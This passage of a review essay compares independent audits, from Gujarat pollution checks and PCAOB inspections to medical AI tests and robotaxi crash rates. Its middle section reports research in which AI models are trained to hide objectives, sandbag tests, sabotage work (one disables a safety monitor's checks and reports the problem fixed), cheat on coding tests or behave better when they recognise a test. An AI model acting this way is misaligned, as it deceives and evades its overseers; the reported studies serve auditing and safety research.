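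Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some indication of what individual parts of the package did. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement too. People who cite Gujarat to support paying auditors from a common fund are therefore relying on a part of the package that nobody has tested alone.

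The blog gulzar05 (2015) called the result obvious and the old system a straw man, since some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, but the blog's examples suggest that they overlooked some exceptions. The straw man objection still has little force for AI and medical devices, where some arrangements are close to the one that failed in Gujarat. European device makers choose and pay their notified bodies, and Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

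Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. In 2015 the board extended random assignment to the whole state. Software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors decide who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL describes this expansion but gives no figures on whether auditors have remained accurate since. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

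### Workplace inspections

The Gujarat study compares two ways of running audits, but it doesn't test whether a check reduces harm compared with no check. Studies of government inspections provide better evidence on that question. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries in California, which the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection, with 409 similar workplaces that had not been inspected.

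*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the Department of Labor's review of a study by Levine and colleagues, reports that injuries fell by 9.5 per cent after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. They counted injuries through workers' compensation claims, and inspections may have changed what people reported. But if workers had merely stopped claiming for minor injuries, the total cost would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of claims.

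Despite its title, the study is not quite a randomised experiment. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names, so they built the comparison group from firms of the same industry, region and type. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later supported the finding in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They studied randomly allocated federal inspections and found 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over the following five years. They also calculated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would have the greatest effect.

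These inspectors did not depend on the workplaces for business, and they had legal powers. The studies are good evidence that such inspections can reduce harm, but they provide little support for audits by private firms that have neither this independence nor these powers.

### Competition among emissions testers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards, and the state fixes the price of a test. Since garages cannot compete on price, they may compete by passing cars. The test fee was $11 or $27 at the time, but a loyal customer could bring in repair work worth far more. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests by 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

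Each additional competing station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, each extra competitor led stations to pass about 1 in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect kept growing up to about the sixth nearby competitor.

Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, because they had no repeat measurements like those in Gujarat. Their further comparisons make the inference fairly convincing. Having competitors nearby did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. New stations, which needed to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

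Mechanics could manipulate the test more easily on cars from model year 2000 or earlier, because the rules let those cars pass with two incomplete self-checks instead of one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate for these older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point, but had almost no effect for newer cars. Tests that are harder to fake therefore seem to protect against lenient testers even when customers can choose who tests them.

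Studies of credit rating agencies have found similar results. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. AI auditors could face the same pressure if many of them competed for a handful of developers.

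### Financial audit after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers, inspects and can fine the auditors of listed companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not do so. Companies still pay their own auditors. American financial audit therefore relies mainly on checking the auditors, whereas the Gujarat reform also changed who picks and pays them.

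The board inspects the largest audit firms every year. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers parts of 64 Deloitte audits. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team working on particular topics chose the other 4. They found serious deficiencies in three, meaning that Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In one case, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices a client used to record some of its revenue. A client's accounts may still be accurate despite such a finding.

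The latest PCAOB inspection results, published in August 2026, show a large improvement. The table gives the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
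| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes the improvement to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether audits improved this much. It estimates that earlier trends would have brought the combined rate for the four largest firms to between 14 and 17 per cent, not 8, and that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop. It also notes that the SEC had meanwhile replaced nearly the whole board and cut its budget, and that the four reports were dated across nine weeks, though the previous year's all had the same date. The article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

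Other figures are mixed. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the board's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties halved. But inspectors still faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That figure doesn't settle the matter, because the suspicion is that the largest firms in particular receive favours.

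The figures cannot show whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient. The PCAOB warns that its sample is not representative and that results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. Its inspectors also see only the auditor's files and the client's public statements. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated the measurements at the chimney, so a change in the auditors' honesty could not be confused with a change in the inspectors' leniency. Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" would face the same difficulty as the PCAOB if it only read the auditors' paperwork.

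### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first prominent legal requirement to audit a type of algorithm. It bars employers from using software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

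For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the published audits and notices of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer that publishes nothing may therefore be breaking the law, may be outside it, or may use no such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse figures decided that the law did not cover them.

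Research cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. The city's rules specify what to calculate, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city had particular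 trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

This repeat check of the regulator's work was small, but the gap between 17 and 1 is as striking as any finding from Gujarat. In New York, however, most employers published no audit at all, so the problem arose before any auditor could be lenient.

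### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Their duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children, that may come from the algorithms that choose what users see. The first audit reports appeared at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, produced 17 of the first 19, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025).

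These auditors failed most of their clients, although on a simple reading of the theory they should have passed them. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every platform except Wikipedia received a negative overall conclusion in the first year, and that 19 of the 23 audited services did in the second. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, counted only 11 per cent negative opinions in the first year and 6 per cent in the second. The two counts presumably differ because KPMG counted opinions on individual duties, and failing a single duty can make the overall conclusion negative even when a platform passes on most of the others.

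Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and found them "not very ambitious". Auditors left gaps that the law did not permit, seemed reluctant to interpret the law, and rarely assessed systemic risks in any meaningful way, especially those from recommendation algorithms. In some reports, they measured compliance against benchmarks that the platforms themselves had defined. Methods and technical depth also varied considerably between platforms.

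This suggests a form of leniency that would not show up in pass rates. An auditor can report a dozen minor failings, which makes the audit look strict, and still decline to say whether the platform's main algorithm is dangerous. Nobody has shown that the auditors did this to please their clients. They may have lacked the expertise, or feared liability for interpreting a new law that no court had clarified.

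A European Commission official was more positive, telling MLex that auditors had done the first round diligently and that it was largely a success, with many companies already correcting problems. This suggests that the findings led to some action, though the Commission runs the scheme and has an interest in its success. Zornetta (2026), who studied how auditors checked the platforms' transparency reports, notes that such reports can guide policy only if someone can reliably verify them. No one has yet repeated the auditors' tests independently, so the accuracy of those tests is unknown. X changed its auditor after the first round, as the law allows, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that does this wants a better auditor or a more lenient one.

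### What carries over to autonomous systems

Of all the parts of the Gujarat experiment, the repeat measurements would be the easiest to copy for some autonomous systems and the hardest for others. A second team could drive a robotaxi through the same staged scenes and count how often it detects the dummy. Or the team could send an AI model a fresh set of disguised requests for attack software and compare the share that gets past the filter with the first auditor's figure. Both teams would need the same version of the system, so the company would have to keep a copy of what the first team tested. Judgements of a company's safety culture can't be checked this way, so a dishonest auditor could pass off leniency as a difference of opinion.

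An agreed measure does not guarantee that audits happen. The impact ratio is about as clear a measure as AI auditing is likely to get, but New York's law still produced few audits because employers decided whether it applied to them. Platforms covered by the EU's Act could not opt out this way, since the Commission names them, but they had no comparable measure of systemic risk. Illinois specifies which AI developers need an audit but sets no measure of safety, so its audits may turn out more like the European ones.

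Having few firms to audit also makes random repeat checks less likely to catch a dishonest auditor. With one reading in five repeated at random, a Gujarat auditor who falsified results at ten plants had about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of those results would be checked. An auditor with one large AI client, whose audit faced the same one-in-five chance of a repeat, would escape 80 per cent of the time. Repeating a random part of every audit would make more sense than repeating the whole audit of one company in five.

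Random assignment also becomes harder with few clients. An auditor may need months to understand a frontier developer's systems, and would lose much of that knowledge if the assignment changed every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when learning about a client takes a lot of work. They add that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests concern for reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

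Governments could do some of the checks themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit systems, including those for aircraft and for nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe and a few firms dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave governance audits and most black-box tests to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their comparison does not measure which systems prevent harm, so it is weaker support for public auditing than the California inspections.

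All of these methods are less effective when failures are rare. In Gujarat, more than 40 per cent of readings at the untreated plants were over the limit, so false passes were common and a modest number of repeat visits exposed them. Autonomous systems fail dangerously far less often, so an auditor who wrongly passes one will probably look right for a long time. Repeat measurements could still catch an auditor who invented test results, but not one who honestly ran the wrong tests.

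## Experiments on finding hidden faults in AI models

Researchers can check whether auditors run the right tests by deliberately training a fault into an AI model, such as flattering its users or intentionally failing certain tests. They give the model to auditors who do not know what the fault is, let them investigate for a limited time, and compare their report with the planted fault.

Researchers can measure how well auditors find faults by planting the faults themselves. Because they know how many there are, they can calculate the share that auditors find. If they include some sound models, they can count false alarms too. Ordinary audits cannot be scored this way, because when an auditor reports no serious fault in a new model, usually nobody knows whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something.

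The higher the auditors' success rate, the more a clean report lowers the chance that a model has a serious fault. Suppose 1 in 10 models has such a fault and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 80 per cent of faults, a clean report lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If they find only 35 per cent, the chance is still about 7 per cent.

### The 2025 game at Anthropic

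Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They expected auditors to find more if they could also inspect a model's internals, train it further and read outside material such as its training data. Experiments with planted faults have since tested all three kinds of access.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these experiments in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the set-up. One team trained a language model to exploit known errors in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. A model with this objective gives answers that the reward model will score highly, whether or not they help the user. Other teams then investigated the language model using conversations,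 tools for reading its internals, and searches of its training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, especially on training data, which Brundage and colleagues would give auditors only at level 3 and above of their scale. But there were only four teams. If access to the data made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

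### AI agents as auditors

A person can play the same game only once, because they then know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent and run it many times with and without a given tool to compare the results. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic on the game that Marks and colleagues had designed.

Their agent could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internals. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess and stopped looking elsewhere. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and reading the internals were both key to winning, which again supports Casper and colleagues. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game,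 so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected. A commenter on their post noted that it had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, including cheating on programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. In a simple success rate, missing one of these has the same weight as missing flattery.

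### What AuditBench found about tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 altered versions of one language model. They planted 14 behaviours, including inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating other users normally. They planted each behaviour by training the model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

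The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated every altered model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper AI | 58.0% |
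| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper AI | 53.2% |
| The auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer, with help from a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

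The three best tools need only black-box access, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, with an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. These tools made the agent slightly worse on average with the models that had the stronger training against confessing. Changing the model's activity to make it more honest hurt the agent's performance most, because the model often reported faults it did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

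Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to reach the right answer. In one case, the planted fault was cheating on programming tests, and a white-box tool showed that the model was processing the format of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the fault. Agents that could ask the model to continue raw text did not do so in two thirds of their investigations. The helper AI improved the agents' results largely by trying many varied prompts for them.

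These results show that this agent made poor use of a model's internals. A more capable agent, or an experienced person, might do better. The experiment also did not test two kinds of access that Casper and colleagues wanted, because the agent could not read the training data or train the models further. Even the successful black-box tools need more than a normal chat window, because a developer has to let the auditor control the raw text that goes into the model. An auditor negotiating access might get more from that permission than from a copy of the weights without good tools for reading them.

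The scoring was generous. Every model had a planted fault and the agent had ten guesses, so the success rate does not measure false alarms. If an auditor gave a real developer ten suspected faults, at most one of them correct, most of the work would remain.

### False alarms and further training

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic measured false alarms in a harder game. They gave five models to a team of three or four auditors. Two of the models concealed abilities on some tests. The other three were honest but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages.

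In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could talk to the models and inspect their internals, but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They judged all three honest models to be concealing abilities and missed one of the two that were. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They then caught the model they had missed but still got three of the five wrong, the same number as if they had labelled every model as concealing abilities.

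Training was still the most useful form of access. After training on a single correct example from a test, both concealing models performed at their full ability on it. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter much for many audits. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack can train it on a few examples and measure what it can then do, without deciding whether it had been concealing the ability. These results support Casper and colleagues' argument for letting auditors train a model, provided that the method also works when nobody planted the concealment.

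Reading the models' internals gave mixed results. One technique correctly pointed to deception in a model that was concealing something, but it also raised false alarms about honest models, and the auditors found its results hard to trust. Taylor and colleagues caution that results from one team and so few models cannot give a reliable success rate.

### A person working with an agent

Auditors did much better when the faulty models did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs switched off the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed.

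An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the same settings as Anthropic's real pre-release audits. Samuel Bowman, who does the human part of those audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent, and the chance for each of the others below 50 per cent.

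The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were hard to find among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

Treutlein and colleagues present this as a basic check, since they did not train the saboteurs to hide. The experiment also tested the method without an independent auditor, because Bowman works for Anthropic, knows its systems and helped write the paper. An outsider with the same two hours might miss more, particularly without knowing what normal work there looks like.

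### Whether AI can judge what it finds

An auditor also has to decide which findings matter and what to investigate next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking AI models which of two proposals for safety research was better. It compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers on 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. Chance could explain almost all the models' scores. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

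Some of the errors would be worrying in an auditor. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. An AI auditor with the same habit might prefer a company document that neatly answers its question over one that reveals a serious problem.

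The human benchmark is also weak, since researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77 per cent by having them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then keeping only judgements with strong confidence and a clear difference in score. A model that disagrees with the researchers might therefore occasionally be right. Choosing research proposals also differs from judging evidence about a finished system, and nobody has run the same test on audit findings.

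The results still support using AI to search and people to make the final judgement, as in the saboteur experiment. They also suggest that human auditors should discuss their conclusions with a colleague before signing. If an auditor's agent runs on a model from the company under audit, the audit loses some technical independence in IEEE's sense.

### When a model recognises a test

Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, so a model that passes a test may not behave the same way in use, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. In the earlier example, auditors found 80 per cent of faults, and a clean report lowered the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If faulty models recognised half of the audits and behaved well during them, the auditors would find only 40 per cent of faults, and the chance of a fault after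 a clean report would be about 6 per cent.

When a model fails a test, the result is still informative, because the bad behaviour did occur. Running the same test more times doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests, since the model may recognise it every time. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Krywko reports that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found small differences in how models behave depending on who they think is asking. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, so it is harder for auditors to notice.

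More realistic tests help somewhat. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had an automated auditor repeatedly criticise and rewrite its own messages to make them more like real use. The models it tested then said less often that they suspected a test, though a model could suspect one without saying so.

### Planted and natural faults

The main objection to these experiments is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and there is evidence for both.

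Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had altered by training each on a narrow subject. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original version while both processed unrelated web text. The differences often revealed the subject. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, showed traces of cooking. An AI agent given these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. A fault that develops gradually during broad training may leave no such trace, so success with planted faults could make white-box tools look better than they are.

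In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several methods to plant the same harmless habits in AI models, including a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each habit about equally often. One white-box tool identified the habit 41 per cent of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16 per cent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. When the researchers mixed the habit into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, it was usually among the hardest to find.

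Minder and colleagues suggested making planted faults more realistic by adding unrelated material to the training. Szablewski and colleagues found this unreliable. In eight comparisons using the same tool, it made the fault clearly harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Planting a fault crudely can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, showed that some published test models had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, one white-box tool improved most at finding the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This correlation comes from one tool and small models, but it means a white-box tool may fail in an experiment partly because the researchers damaged the model. Taylor and colleagues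 add that the faults in their experiment may have been harder to find than accidental ones because a team had designed them to fool the auditors.

The success rates from these experiments cannot be used as the chance of finding a natural fault. In AuditBench, the average across tools ranged from 22 to 51 per cent depending only on how the researchers planted the behaviours and trained the models not to confess. These choices can also change how the tools rank. Claims about white-box tools are especially uncertain, because many of the best results came from comparing a model with the version from before the fault was added. An auditor checking a small update could make that comparison if the developer supplied the old version, but for an entirely new model there may be nothing suitable to compare it with.

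The experiments can still expose weak audits. An audit that misses an openly destructive model deserves little confidence, whatever natural faults are like. Developers could make the tests more realistic by keeping old versions of models in which users later discovered serious faults, and giving them to auditors who had not heard about the faults. Such faults would be natural and known, although they would probably be easier to find than faults that users never noticed.

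## Independent measurements of autonomous systems in use

Once clinics or cities use an autonomous system, outsiders can check whether it handles real patients, streets and faults as well as its maker's tests suggested. Some of the best data are on robotaxis and programs that screen for diabetic eye disease.

### Programs that look for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. England's National Health Service (NHS) photographs diabetic patients' retinas every year or two, and up to three trained graders examine the pictures. Several companies sell programs that could do part of this work. A program's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

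A company usually tests only its own product, on patients it has chosen. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first program the FDA cleared to detect diabetic retinopathy autonomously. Its trial had 900 participants at 10 primary-care sites, and *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that the program had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, tested a rival program on photographs from 101,710 patient visits. Several of them worked for its maker, Eyenuk. Even if both trials were honest, a hospital could not use them to choose between the two programs, because one may have had clearer photographs or more patients with obvious disease.

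In a head-to-head test, outsiders run several programs on the same photographs and compare the answers with the same human grades. Researchers led by Aaron Lee at the University of Washington published an early large test in January 2021. They gave seven programs for detecting diabetic eye disease, made by five companies, 311,604 photographs of 23,724 American veterans, according to HealthDay (2021). Sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent. At worst, about 17 in every 100 people whom a program cleared had the disease. Most of the programs did no better than human graders, though two were more sensitive. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reported that the programs performed worse than their makers claimed. These results are old, and the companies have had years to change their software.

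The recent English test was larger and covered a more varied population. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited the makers of 25 programs, and eight took part. The researchers used 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. Makers sent their software to a secure server and never saw the human grades. None of the programs had been trained on these photographs. The researchers had no commercial interest in any program, and the NHS and two charities paid for the work. The test comes close to full independence as IEEE defines it, except that makers could decline to take part.

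The table shows the sensitivity of the least and most sensitive programs for each type of disease.

| Disease, according to human graders | Lowest sensitivity | Highest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any disease that needs referral to hospital | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| Mild to moderate, with damage near the centre of the retina | 79.5% | 98.3% |
| Moderate to severe | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Proliferative, the most advanced stage | 95.8% | 99.5% |

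The NHS requires human graders to catch more than 85 per cent of patients who need referral, so the least sensitive program fell just short of that standard. For the most advanced active disease, first-round human graders caught 96.4 per cent of cases, about the same as the programs. Rudnicka and colleagues warn that the comparison favours the humans. A second grader looks at only 10 per cent of the photographs that the first grader considers clear, so many of the first grader's misses are never found.

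The programs differed much more in specificity. The share of people with no visible retinopathy whom they wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3 to 61.4 per cent. Rudnicka and colleagues have in mind a service where programs clear the low-risk patients and humans grade the rest. A false alarm there would take up a grader's time rather than lead to an unnecessary hospital visit, but a program that flags most people without retinopathy would save graders little work.

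All eight makers had a CE mark for a middle-risk medical device or were waiting for one, so a hospital could not use the mark to tell whether a program would raise false alarms for 4 or 61 per cent of healthy patients. An outside test could improve care here even if no maker changed its product, because hospitals could use the results to buy a better program.

About 41 per cent of the people this London service screens are south Asian, 29 per cent White and 17 per cent Black. The programs' sensitivity to the two most serious stages of disease was similar across ages, sexes, ethnic groups and levels of deprivation, but it varied more for milder disease. A single program's false alarm rate could differ by up to 44 percentage points between groups, though the gap was only half a point for the most consistent program. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the programs performed equitably, which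 is reasonable for detecting serious disease but seems too generous for false alarms.

Seventeen of the invited programs are missing from the results, including IDx-DR and Google's. Makers who expected a poor result had good reason to stay away, so the eight may be better than the market as a whole. The researchers also used stored photographs, and no doctor treated anyone based on a program's answer, so the test measured the programs' accuracy but not whether using them prevents blindness. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* finds a similar gap across the American market, where the overwhelming majority of AI devices have not been linked to a prospective study of patient outcomes.

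### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls are a cruder measure, but they cover hundreds of devices on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

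Lee and colleagues counted a device as clinically validated if the FDA's public summary reported either a new trial or a test on existing patient data. Devices without such validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 903 devices from the same FDA list. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices that had no clinical study, compared with 2.6 per cent of those that had one. Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was far larger than the difference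 between them.

Hardware may explain part of the raw gap, because a clinical study of an algorithm will not reveal an equipment fault such as a faulty power supply. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 per cent of software-only devices.

Makers have recalled unvalidated devices more often, but it is much less certain that the missing validation studies were the reason. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study and accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early, but the companies' devices may also have more users to notice problems. Neither team separated studies by outsiders from studies by makers, so the results provide little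 evidence about independent validation in particular.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Analysts have compared its rate with that of human drivers in several ways.

Waymo's own analysis covers the most driving. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer of both crashes that set off an airbag and crashes that caused any reported injury. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

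The 94 per cent reduction is imprecise because it is based on few crashes. Waymo translates it into 47 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. Even if the human figure is exactly right, a standard calculation puts the true reduction between about 82 and 99 per cent, which would still be a large improvement.

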